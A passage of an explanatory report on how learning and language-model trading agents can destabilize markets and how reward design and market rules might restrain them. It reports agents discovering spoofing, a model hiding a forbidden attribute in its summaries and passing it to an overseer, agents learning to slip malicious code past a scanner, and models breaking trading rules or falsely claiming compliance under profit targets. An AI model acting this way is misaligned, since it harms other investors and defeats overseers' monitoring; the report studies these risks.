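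Only the value traders, who buy at the bottom, profit from the selling in this market. After the larger sale, the investors with DeepSeek agents ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares. Because of this loss, their agents do not meet the first of the five conditions. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fall deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%.

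Simple rules outside the language model worked much better. Freezing all the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp drop brought both falls back to what they would have been without agents. A loss limit that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% did the same in the larger sale and removed most of the extra fall in the smaller one. With a stop-loss that sold an agent's holding at the same point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

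A trading pause modelled on the one US exchanges use for shares in large companies was less effective. It stopped trading twice in a typical run of the larger sale, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on nine answers from each model in each market situation. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, the share of runs in which the agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents. The agents also never learned from their losses, whereas an investor who had lost 7% in an hour might well switch the agent off.

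The simulated market resembled the market for a thinly traded share, so a few hundred agents would not have this effect on a large company's shares. But Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. A small fraction of them holding the same obscure share would be enough to match the simulation.

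### Learning to leave too early

Agents that do learn from losses can make a market more fragile too. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied investors in a mutual fund who must decide whether to withdraw their money early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay for withdrawals, so they reduce what is left for everyone else. In their main setting there are 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw, and one who stays receives

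2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number of investors who withdraw, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strong the fund's investments are. Staying is better whenever θ is above 0.5 if nobody withdraws, but only when θ is above about 0.76 if the other 29 investors all withdraw. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do, so a run on the fund can happen simply because investors expect one.

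The Q-learning agents nearly always made the same choice as one another at each value of θ, switching from withdrawing to staying at a single cutoff. Agents built on a language model, DeepSeek's R1, made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some of them withdrew in the middle range of θ.

Anand and colleagues then changed the risk without changing the average return. An investor who stayed received the full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The change shouldn't affect an investor who cares only about average returns, and it hardly affected the language-model agents. But the Q-learning agents began to withdraw far too often, even from strong funds. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which someone burned by a stove avoids it and so never learns that it is usually cold.

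This can happen because of how the agents learn. At θ = 0.8, with nobody withdrawing, staying pays 2 four times out of five, an average of 1.6. The learning rate is 0.1, so each default cuts the estimated value of staying by a tenth. Starting from 1.6, five defaults in a row bring the estimate down to 0.94, below the certain 1 from withdrawing. Any five draws have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all being defaults, but each agent faces the same θ roughly 20,000 times in training.

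After that, the agent tries staying only when it explores, which it does less and less as training goes on. A default also hits all the remaining investors at once, so many agents can become cautious together. Once all the others are withdrawing, staying earns an average of only 1.05, compared with 1 for withdrawing, so an agent has little reason to switch back. The agents all end up earning 1 when they could have earned 1.6.

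This herding benefited no one, and the agents arrived at it by maximizing their own reward. The result also complicates any simple ranking of the technologies. Language-model agents sold together in Wang and Saxena's market but disagreed in the fund. The two experiments used different DeepSeek models and posed different problems. In the market, the agents all saw the same falling price, while in the fund each had to guess what the others would do.

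### From the simulation to the market

Goldstein argues that simulations of this kind are a good guide to real markets. Human subjects may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market because they know which one they are in, but he writes that this is unlikely to be a concern with AI agents because "they do not know the difference between the two". In his presentation slides, Goldstein (2026) claimed only that experiments on AI are less subject to this problem.

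The claim is right about a simple Q-learner, which observes only a few numbers. But an experiment can also mislead because its market differs from the real one, however little the agent knows. Goldstein's planning speculators learned alongside one another in the same market. Rival firms would train their agents separately, each in its own simulator, so the agents might not respond to one another's signals when they met. They might also face many more rivals.

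Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained deep reinforcement-learning investors in a market with realistic price patterns and compared them with an investor who knew exactly how the market worked. The programs learned roughly the right behaviour but fell short of the benchmark when many of them interacted. One likely reason is that each program experiments while the others are trying to learn, which makes the market harder for all of them to interpret.

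This is evidence against a crowd of agents learning to coordinate a bubble. It is weaker evidence against a handful of large speculators doing so, which is the case Dou describes. It also gives no reason to worry less about herding, because agents that learn badly can still make the same mistake at the same time.

Language-model agents raise a different problem because they can recognize past events. Wang and Saxena replayed a false news report from 2013 that had briefly shaken the US stock market. When the report named the president at the time, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 incident or called the report a hoax. When they replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases.

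Gemini had recognized an old event, which is not quite the same as realizing that it was in an experiment. Either way, its calm response to the original report is weak evidence of how it would respond to a new one. An agent's training data probably includes accounts of the 2010 and 2020 crises, so a firm that tests the agent on them could also misjudge how it would respond to a new crisis.

Tran and Yu found that even trivial changes could alter an agent's behaviour. They trained a small model through self-play to set prices, and it learned to add a fixed amount to its costs, which brought it close to the competitive price. When they multiplied every price and cost by ten, as if the currency had changed, the model kept adding the same amount and charged far too little.

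Simulations are therefore most useful for showing that an agent can learn a given kind of behaviour. They are much less reliable for estimating how often, or at what size of shock, it would do so in a real market.

### Telling an incentive from herding

Volatility and trading volume cannot show whether traders are stabilizing a market, let alone why. Aldridge compares a market where traders follow the last price move with one where the same number trade against it. The two markets have the same volatility, the same volume and the same frequency of bad periods. But if the traders move the price about as much as news does, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average when they follow the last move and 1.2 when they trade against it.

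An observer can tell the difference from the order of price moves by counting how often a rise follows a rise or a fall follows a fall. If traders move the price a tenth as much as news does, Aldridge's formula implies that about 2,700 observations are enough to identify the direction of the feedback with at most a 5% chance of error. With one price a minute, that is about seven trading days. The observer still cannot infer a motive from the count, because a speculator who creates a bubble and a herd that follows one both push the price further in the direction it is already going.

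Positions taken before a shock are more informative. An agent that expects to gain from a crash would enter it with a short position, options that pay if the price falls, or cash set aside to buy at the bottom. Wang and Saxena's agents entered holding shares and lost money. A short position alone proves little, since many traders hold one as insurance. It would be stronger evidence if an agent sold more aggressively when it had bet more on a fall, across shocks of similar size. The DeepSeek agents instead sold most readily when the fall was costing them money.

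Checking positions can also miss a guilty agent, because a market maker that withholds its offers, as in the Treasury example, does not need to bet on a fall.

A firm with the agent and a simulator could run two more decisive tests. In one, it retrains the agent without rewarding profit from crises. In the other, it keeps that reward and the agent's usual trading costs, but changes the simulation so that the agent's trades no longer move the price for anyone. The table gives the expected results.

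| Type of agent | Without crisis profit | Without effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| Herds and loses money | Keeps selling | Keeps selling |
| Rides other traders' selling | Stops | Keeps selling |
| Has an incentive to destabilize | Stops | Stops |

Retraining matters because an already trained agent may keep selling out of habit after the reason to sell is gone. In the worked example in the second section, an agent retrained without the crisis profit would learn that every sale loses 1. The fund investors who had learned to withdraw too early would keep doing so, because they never made a crisis profit.

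If several speculators create a bubble together, the second test has to remove the whole group's effect on the price. Removing only one agent's effect leaves the others' bubble intact, and that agent may keep trading to profit from it. Tran and Yu's method can help identify the group's members. The firm would copy the simulated market, make one speculator sell early in the copy, and check whether the others changed their behaviour by more than the lower price alone would explain.

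Another test is to divide the same agents among different numbers of owners, as Brock and colleagues did with their simulated batteries. An incentive to destabilize should weaken as each owner's influence over the price shrinks. But 400 agents that all sell in response to the same price fall would do as much damage with 400 owners as with one.

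## Changing what the agent is rewarded for

The retraining test in the previous section removes crisis profit from an agent's reward to find out why it sells. A firm could also make such a change permanent, so that causing a crisis no longer pays. In the worked example from the second section, a small change is enough, because selling costs the agent 1 and raises its expected crisis profit by only 1.5. The table shows how large a change would stop the agent from starting a crisis, and how large a change would stop it from deepening one with a sale that costs 1 and raises its crisis profit from 50 to 52.

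| Change to the reward | To stop it starting a crisis | To stop it deepening one |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each sale | Above 0.5 | Above 1 |
| Cap on crisis profit | Below about 33 | Below 51 |
| Weight on later profit | Below about 0.67 | Below 0.5 |

To set the penalty or the weight, a designer must know what a sale costs, how much it raises the chance of a crisis, and what the agent would make from a crisis. The cap against starting a crisis depends only on the first two. The increase in the chance of a crisis is the hardest of the three to estimate, because crises are rare. If a sale raises that chance by 6 percentage points instead of 3, the penalty must exceed 2, the cap must be below about 17, and the weight must be below a third.

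### Charging the agent for the instability it adds

A designer could charge the agent for the harm that its own actions add:

r′ = r − β [ H(a) − H(a₀) ]

Here r is the ordinary reward, H(a) is the expected loss to everyone else after action a, a₀ is a default action such as not trading, and β sets the size of the charge. In the worked example, selling raises other people's expected loss from 20 to 50, so the charge is 30β, and any β above 1/60 makes selling unprofitable. If β is 1, selling would be profitable only if the agent made more than about 1,033 from a crisis, which is more than everyone else loses, so the designer doesn't need to know the agent's profit. The agent can still cause a crisis and gain from it, but causing it now costs more than it brings in, so the third of the five conditions fails.

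H(a₀) is hard to measure because a firm can observe what happened after a sale in a real market, but not what would have happened without it. The firm could penalize the agent by a little over 10 whenever a crisis follows one of its sales. With a 5% chance of a crisis, the penalty averages just over 0.5 per sale, which is enough. But two in five of those crises would have happened anyway, and an agent whose sales did no harm would be penalized too.

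In a simulator, the designer can replay the same random events with and without the agent's influence. Nandi and colleagues ran each trading strategy twice, once in a market where prices responded to displayed orders and once in a market where they did not, and compared the trader's final wealth. The difference is what the strategy gains from moving prices. If a designer subtracts this gain from the reward, the agent is rewarded only for what it would have made without moving prices.

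The result depends on how strongly simulated prices respond to an imbalance between buy and sell orders. Nandi and colleagues estimated this response from one day of Nasdaq data. An imbalance moved Microsoft's price about 27 times as far as Apple's, relative to each share's gap between buying and selling prices, so a charge based on Apple would be far too low for Microsoft.

Removing one agent at a time also gives misleading answers when several agents cause the harm. In the earlier example of predatory trading, a lender forces a trader to sell if the price falls by six points. If two rivals each sell enough to cause that fall alone, removing either one would not prevent the forced sale, so neither is charged for it. The definition of harm also matters, because a charge for any price movement would penalize a value trader who corrects a mistaken price.

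### An agent that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a program to recognize spoofing and used it to penalize a trading agent for that behaviour. This penalty doesn't require an estimate of harm.

The simulated market contained 500 traders who placed random orders around their own valuations, 500 who traded when the price differed from their valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted price moves from the balance of the order book. Byrd added a hand-written spoofer, and the fast traders lost money to it. The spoofer bought shares, used misleading buy orders to push the price up, and then sold.

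Byrd cut every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions, about 2.6 million in total, and trained neural networks to pick out the 3.2% that came from the spoofer. The network Byrd chose used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On about 520,000 sequences held back for testing, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one of the spoofer's sequences.

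Q-learning agents then took the spoofer's place. Their reward was the profit or loss on each position they closed, minus a small cost for every request they sent to the exchange. Each trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more. One version could only buy at the going price, sell its holding or wait, while the others could also place orders below the best price and cancel them. For one of these, Byrd reduced the reward from each profitable trade according to the recognizer's score Θ, which runs from 0 to 1:

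r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

Another kept its ordinary reward, but Byrd made it less likely to choose actions that the recognizer would score highly.

| Agent | Average score | Agent's daily profit | Fast traders' daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to cancel, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
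| Guided through its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The unguided agent discovered spoofing within ten simulated days, although Byrd had rewarded it only for profit. This is good evidence for the fourth condition, discovery through training, at least where some traders are easy to fool. Both guided agents scored at least 90% lower and stayed profitable. They also avoided the unguided agent's rare but very large losses. Byrd suspects those losses came from misleading orders that were filled by accident.

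However, the guided agents may still have misled other traders. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't cancel orders, and the fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much as they had lost to that agent. Spoofing works by fooling these fast traders, so the guided agents may have found a way to fool them that the recognizer missed. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only behaviour the recognizer detects, and this recognizer had learned from a single hand-written strategy.

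The formula can also leave spoofing more profitable than trading without it. At a score of 0.755, the agent keeps about a quarter of its reward. If that score applied to every trade, spoofing would still be worth about $15,000 a day, compared with the $405 available to an agent that couldn't spoof. A designer who uses this formula therefore has to know how much more profitable the unwanted behaviour is than the alternatives.

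A more sensitive recognizer might penalize honest trading. Nandi and colleagues ran automated searches for ways to evade fixed surveillance rules by splitting up orders. A learned detector caught the resulting strategies in all 2,400 test sessions, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions.

### Capping or excluding crisis profit

A cap replaces the reward r with min(r, K) during a crisis. If K is zero, the agent gains nothing from a crisis, so the first condition fails. A higher cap leaves some gain but can still keep it below what the agent loses by causing the crisis. Caps work particularly well at discouraging the agent from deepening a crisis, because profit beyond the cap adds no reward.

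But the designer has to define a crisis in advance. If the definition is a fall of 10% in a day, the agent can take its profit after a fall of 9%. A cap on rewarded gains can also drive away useful buyers. Suppose an agent that buys from forced sellers has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40. It makes 10 on average, and its purchases slow the fall. If its gains count only up to 33, its average reward becomes a loss of 3.5, and training will teach it to stop buying when buyers are most needed.

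Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to exclude only the profit that comes from influencing the market. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A market price is one of their examples, since influencing it deliberately may be illegal. Training then maximizes

U(a, Z(ā))

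where a is the agent's action, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is the course that the delicate part would have taken after the default. Everything else follows from what the agent actually does.

If market stress is the delicate part and the default is not to sell, the calculation keeps the chance of a crisis at 2% whatever the agent does. Selling still costs 1 but adds no crisis profit, so the agent's expected reward drops from 1 to 0. The designer doesn't need to estimate the agent's gain. The agent can still profit from a crisis that happens anyway, so useful buyers have no reason to leave.

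Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still in the way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. A trading agent of this kind might likewise profit from a crisis it had caused by mistake.

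The designer must also know what would have happened after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding that part at its current value. In general, no experiment can measure these separate effects more than one step ahead without further assumptions. Those assumptions are easier to justify in a simulator than in a real market.

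Choosing the delicate part is also a problem. If a designer holds the whole price fixed, the agent no longer learns that large orders are expensive, so it may trade far too much. The calculation above avoids this only because it keeps the cost of 1 and removes only the effect on market stress.

Removing the incentive also does not prevent accidental harm. In a simulated news service, a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. In markets they often are bad, as the large seller in 2010 and the herding agents in the previous section show.

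### Shortening the horizon

How short the horizon must be depends on how long after the sale the crisis comes. A discount factor below about 0.67 is enough if the crisis comes one step after the sale, and a factor below about 0.96 is enough if it comes ten steps after it. The designer therefore has to know how many of the agent's steps would pass between the sale and the profit.

The same discount applies to honest plans. With a discount factor of 0.67 per step, spending 1 now is worthwhile only if it brings in about 58 after ten steps. A short horizon also doesn't stop strategies that are profitable almost immediately, such as spoofing, withholding liquidity or bidding high in an electricity auction.

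Training can bring the incentive back even in agents with a discount factor of zero, which value only their immediate reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a simple repeated choice. One action lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. These agents should never take it, even though always taking it averages 0 per round and never taking it averages −0.5. In a market, the equivalent would be a costly sale that makes a later crisis more likely.

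Ordinary training with a discount factor of zero worked as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to take the action that gave up immediate reward for later reward. Agents that had been taking this action tended to be receiving the later reward when the method compared results, so they were less likely to be replaced.

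Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs. In 80–90% of steps in those runs, the agent took the action that lowers immediate reward but raises later reward. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it tends to take this action just when the previous one is raising its reward, and it credits the increase to the current action instead of the previous one.

A trading firm could bring the incentive back in the same way if it trains many short-sighted agents and keeps the ones with the highest annual profits. If an agent has a habit that makes profitable crises more likely, the firm may select it without knowing why it did well. To prevent this, the firm would also have to choose agents by their profit over a short horizon, such as the next minute, and few firms would do that.

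Language-model agents can adapt to a payment rule without being told what it is. In one version of the market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents came to use fewer tokens (the pieces of text these models read and write) and became less accurate. The researchers had not specified a reward function, told the agents the payment rule or given them feedback.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the agents between copies of the environment after every step, so that each agent's investment benefits the next one to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of their simple tests but did not work in a simulated news service. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in the same kind of service, moving the agents slowed the drift in users' interests at first but eventually led to more drift. A firm could use this method in simulated markets, but not once the agents trade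 in the real market, because it has no copies.

### Replacing foresight with approval

A very short-sighted agent is of little use for a task that takes days. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed adding an overseer's judgment of how useful each action will be later. At every step, the agent maximizes

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The researchers proved that such an agent has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but not later ones, using the definition of a control incentive from the second section.

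In one experiment, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

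An overseer of a trading agent could withhold approval from a sale that cost 1 in a calm market and had no apparent purpose. But the approval must not simply equal the expected later profit, because the sale would then earn 1.5 for a cost of 1 and the incentive would return. The MONA paper reports a similar result when approval was based on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the loan task. The agent learned to pass the nationality on to the copy.

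The method does not prevent harm that earns the agent its reward in a single step. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand, so the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. No person can approve thousands of orders a second, so a firm would need a program that had learned to imitate the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested learned approval in a small grid world, where the agents performed worse than they could have. It is still unknown whether longer training would improve them or bring the unwanted strategies back.

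The MONA paper also describes a danger in training an agent against a monitor. Suppose an agent trained to make money on a computer discovers that it can send out ransomware, and the developers penalize it each time a scanner catches the malicious code. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Training against Byrd's recognizer carries the same risk, because the agent can raise its reward by giving up spoofing or by spoofing in a way the recognizer doesn't detect.

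### Limiting expected harm

Constrained optimization starts from a tolerable level of harm, instead of a penalty:

maximize E[profit] subject to E[harm] ≤ h

A common method subtracts β × harm from the reward and raises β during training while the agent exceeds the limit h, so the designer doesn't need to know how profitable the harmful action is. In the worked example, the method would raise β to about 1/60, where selling stops being worthwhile.

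But the agent may treat the limit as a budget. Expected losses to others are 20 if the agent does nothing and 50 if it sells. With a limit of 30, it can sell one time in three and still comply on average. A limit of 20 rules out selling, but only while the market's own risk stays the same. If the market becomes safer and the expected loss without the agent drops to 5, the agent can sell half the time, assuming selling still adds 30. If the market becomes riskier and the loss without the agent rises to 40, the agent can't meet the limit just by staying out. Limiting the harm the agent adds would be better, but that again requires estimating what would have happened without it.

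An average also hides rare failures. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, notes that a program that learns how to carry out large orders might get better prices on average but occasionally fail to complete a sale meant to reduce risk. It therefore calls for hard limits on completion, credit and prices.

Hard limits do not require anyone to estimate the chance of a crisis. A minimum price, for example, would have restrained the large seller in 2010. But an agent can sometimes trade around a hard limit. In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, the limit on order size blocks an order for 60 lots but allows six orders of 10 lots each at the same price.

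### Penalizing impact, and the harm of doing nothing

Impact penalties aim to discourage large side effects without listing them all. The best-known version, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action if it changes how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the reward as

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

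The penalty adds up |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| over the other goals i. Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect if it pursued goal i from then on, ∅ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum can be divided by the total of Q_i(s, ∅) to make the penalty a proportional change, as *Low impact agency* (2023) also does. In the worked example, a large enough λ would make the penalty for disrupting a calm market outweigh the gain, provided the designer had chosen goals that a crisis affects.

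A market maker that withdraws would escape this penalty. Suppose one of the goals is the number of shares other investors can sell near the current price during the next step. The number is 1,000 if the market maker renews its offers and 600 if it does nothing. Renewing them changes the goal by 400, or two-thirds of the baseline, and so incurs a penalty of 0.67λ, while letting them lapse incurs none. The formula therefore penalizes supplying liquidity as a side effect but doesn't penalize withdrawing it, even though withdrawals made both the 2010 and 2020 episodes worse.

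*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares acting with not acting at each step, partly to ensure that "not acting incurs zero penalty". If a market maker's offers stay in the market until they are taken or cancelled, cancelling them counts as an action and can incur a penalty. The market maker can still avoid the penalty by waiting for other traders to use up its offers and not replacing them.

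Comparing the market with one in which the agent had never traded would cause a different problem, by giving the agent an incentive to undo its own effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives the example of an agent that rescues a vase, collects the reward and then breaks the vase, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. A trading agent might similarly buy during a fall, take its profit and then push the price back down. In the paper's experiments, the step-by-step baseline did not produce this incentive.

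A better baseline for a market maker would be to keep making its usual offers. Withdrawing them would then carry a penalty of 0.4λ (λ times 400/1,000), and renewing them would carry none. But the designer must decide which offers count as usual in a crisis, when those made on a calm day could ruin the firm. The formula also penalizes improvements as much as damage, so a market maker that offered more than usual in a crisis would be penalized too.

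### Giving a language model a rule book

An agent built on a language model can read rules for its behavior written in plain language. Several recent experiments tested whether such agents follow the rules when they could gain by breaking them.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one that met an environmental regulation charged $5,200. When the instructions stated the regulation as a requirement and didn't mention a fine, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 34% of cases and Gemma 4 in 48%, although five models still complied every time. Stating a penalty can therefore lead some models to weigh the expected fine against the cost of complying,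 and to break the rule when the fine is low.

Profit targets can have a similar effect. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on economic tasks, including managing a portfolio with a limit on position size. None of the models exceeded the limit when a user explicitly asked them to, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when given only a return target.

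The researchers also ran the portfolio task for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. All eight models obeyed the limit during the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could reach the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. The rate stayed at zero in matching runs where the target didn't change. The models were older or smaller than the strongest ones available by then, but a firm could easily set a target without realizing that it was impossible to meet within the rules.

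*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with $100,000 to trade under written market rules. GPT-6 Astra broke a rule in 8% of the orders it submitted, and Claude Fable and Kimi K3 in about 12%. The simulated exchange rejected more of each model's orders when the model was told to maximize profit than when it was told to seek good returns within the rules. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups faced different price movements.

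Some of these violations look more like poor reasoning than a decision to put profit first. In an earlier run, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond a 10% daily limit, but claimed that its order complied with every rule. It then tried to sell at the forbidden price. Some of the instructions also left out details the models needed to check an order.

Luo and colleagues then asked models to check recorded orders. Claude Fable accepted 6% of the forbidden ones when it saw the order, the rules and the state of the account. It accepted 15% when it also saw the trader's explanation, and under 2% when the researchers told it to check each rule explicitly. In any scheme that relies on approval, an agent that explains its trades may therefore win approval for bad ones.

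Reminders about conduct help some models more than others. In the market-making sessions that Nandi and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without a reminder and in 2 of 30 with one. Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely did so either way, and the reminder's only effect was to make it trade less.

These experiments don't show whether a rule book would stop an agent from causing a crisis. The orders in Luo and colleagues' market did not affect prices, and the limits were simple enough for a program to check. A rule such as "do not destabilize the market" is much harder to apply to a single order. The results do show that a written limit is unreliable unless something outside the model enforces it.

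### The cost of adopting limits alone

A firm that changes its agent's reward gives up whatever the agent was earning from instability. That is only 0.5 per sale in the worked example, but Byrd's guided agents earned about a third as much as the agent that spoofed. Limits can also restrict legitimate business. In simulations by Nandi and colleagues, a set of automatic checks on orders reduced Sonnet's completed market-making trades by about 15%. Most rejections came from a rule against quoting at more than two prices on the same side, and few came from the cap on the total size of its orders.

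Competitors without limits would keep the extra profit, and investors might move their money to them. The market would then work like population-based training, rewarding the firms whose agents profit most from crises, even if no firm intended this. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) supports this worry with a related experiment, in which optimizing language models to win over customers, voters and social media users made them behave worse, even when instructed to stay truthful.

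A firm may still have selfish reasons to act first. The agent in the worked example gains 0.5 from a sale that costs others 30. If the firm's other departments would bear more than a sixtieth of that loss, the firm is better off stopping the agent. A large bank that lends to many funds could easily bear that much, while a small trading firm with no other business probably would not. Some limits also protect the firm that adopts them, as Byrd's guidance did by preventing the agent's largest losses.

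The firms with the most to gain from a crisis have the least reason to limit their agents voluntarily. One firm's restraint also does little good if others can do the same damage. If two agents could each push a borrower into a forced sale, stopping one leaves the borrower just as exposed to the other.

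## Market rules, law and supervision

A rule that binds every firm removes the disadvantage of being the only one to hold back. Exchanges and regulators already have several such rules, and wrote most of them after crashes caused by people or simple programs. The rules therefore work without anyone understanding a learning agent, but nobody designed them for learning agents.

### Trading halts and price bands

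US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. After the flash crash, regulators introduced a second mechanism for individual shares. For a large company, trades must normally be within 5% of the average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

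A halt weakens the second of the five conditions, the ability to make a crisis likelier or deeper. In the earlier example of predatory trading, a rival sells six shares to push the price from 116 to 110, where a lender forces another trader to sell. With a halt at 112, the rival has sold only four. Suppose the borrower uses the pause to find cash, and the lender agrees not to act unless the price drops below 108. The rival started with only eight shares, so it can't push the price that low without selling short. But if the borrower finds no cash, the rival sells two more shares when trading resumes and the plan works as before.

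Trading halts can also speed up a fall in prices. Investors who must sell today have a reason to sell before trading stops, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 is the usual example. Under its new circuit breaker, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January, its first day in use. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the breaker that night. The two thresholds were so close together that the first halt gave investors a reason to sell before the second. They also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The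 index fell another 5% on 11 January, with no breaker in force.

Research on other markets is mixed. In a theoretical model by Hui Chen and colleagues, volatility rises as prices approach the level that triggers a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that traders on Nasdaq changed their behaviour in anticipation of a pause. The pauses helped prices adjust to information, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. The US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and an industry review concluded that it had worked as intended.

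A learning agent could exploit the rush to sell before a trading halt in the same way as a forced sale. Lenders keep the triggers for forced sales private, which the section on predatory trading described as an obstacle. Exchanges publish their halt triggers in their rule books, and a designer would naturally include them in a simulator. If an agent learned that selling accelerates once the index is down 4%, it could sell short when the index is down 3.5% and help push it to the 4% mark. Setting the thresholds further apart reduces this danger, because a first halt is then a weaker sign that a second is near.

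Halts also do not affect the first condition. An agent with a short position keeps its profit if the price is still low when trading resumes. Tactics that need only small price movements, such as spoofing, can work well within a 5% band.

### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a program's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. The EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018, and the UK kept the requirement after leaving the EU. The losses at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, in August 2012 show why a kill switch is needed. The firm started using faulty software and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes before its staff stopped the program.

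The kill switch addresses only the fifth condition, that nothing stops the agent, and someone has to know when to use it. Knight's software was losing money fast, so an alarm based on losses could have detected the problem. That alarm would not go off for an agent that profited from instability, because the agent would be making money when conditions were worst for everyone else. A more useful alarm would compare how much the agent is selling with the remaining demand from buyers.

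Stopping an agent's orders does not close its positions. If the agent is short, its owner still gains when the price falls, and immediately buying back everything the agent has sold also moves the price. When the agent is a large market maker, switching it off also withdraws its offers, which may deepen the crisis. A firm could reduce this problem with a partial switch that blocks immediate sales but leaves standing offers to buy in place.

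In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden (2026) asked whether authorities need market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The simulations by Wang and Saxena offer some support, since freezing only the AI agents worked better than an ordinary pause. But nearly all the agents that mattered in those simulations were sellers, and freezing AI agents in a real crash could also remove buyers.

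To freeze only AI agents, an exchange would have to recognize their orders. EU and UK record-keeping rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but the identifier does not indicate whether the algorithm is a fixed rule or a trained network.

### Limits on positions and borrowing

A position limit caps how much of a contract one trader may hold, and therefore how much the trader can gain from a crisis. In the worked example from the second section, the agent makes 50 from a crisis and would have no reason to cause one if it made less than about 33. If profit is proportional to the size of the bet, a limit that cuts the bet by just over a third removes the incentive, without anyone having to work out what the agent is trying to do.

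Such a limit would have helped against a scheme like Enron's, in which cheap trades in physical gas moved the value of a much larger position in financial contracts, but it is less useful when several traders act together. In the predatory trading example, a limit of five shares stops one rival from reaching the lender's trigger, but two rivals can still reach it by selling three each. Regulators usually add together accounts under common control, but they would not do this for two firms whose agents had separately learned the same strategy.

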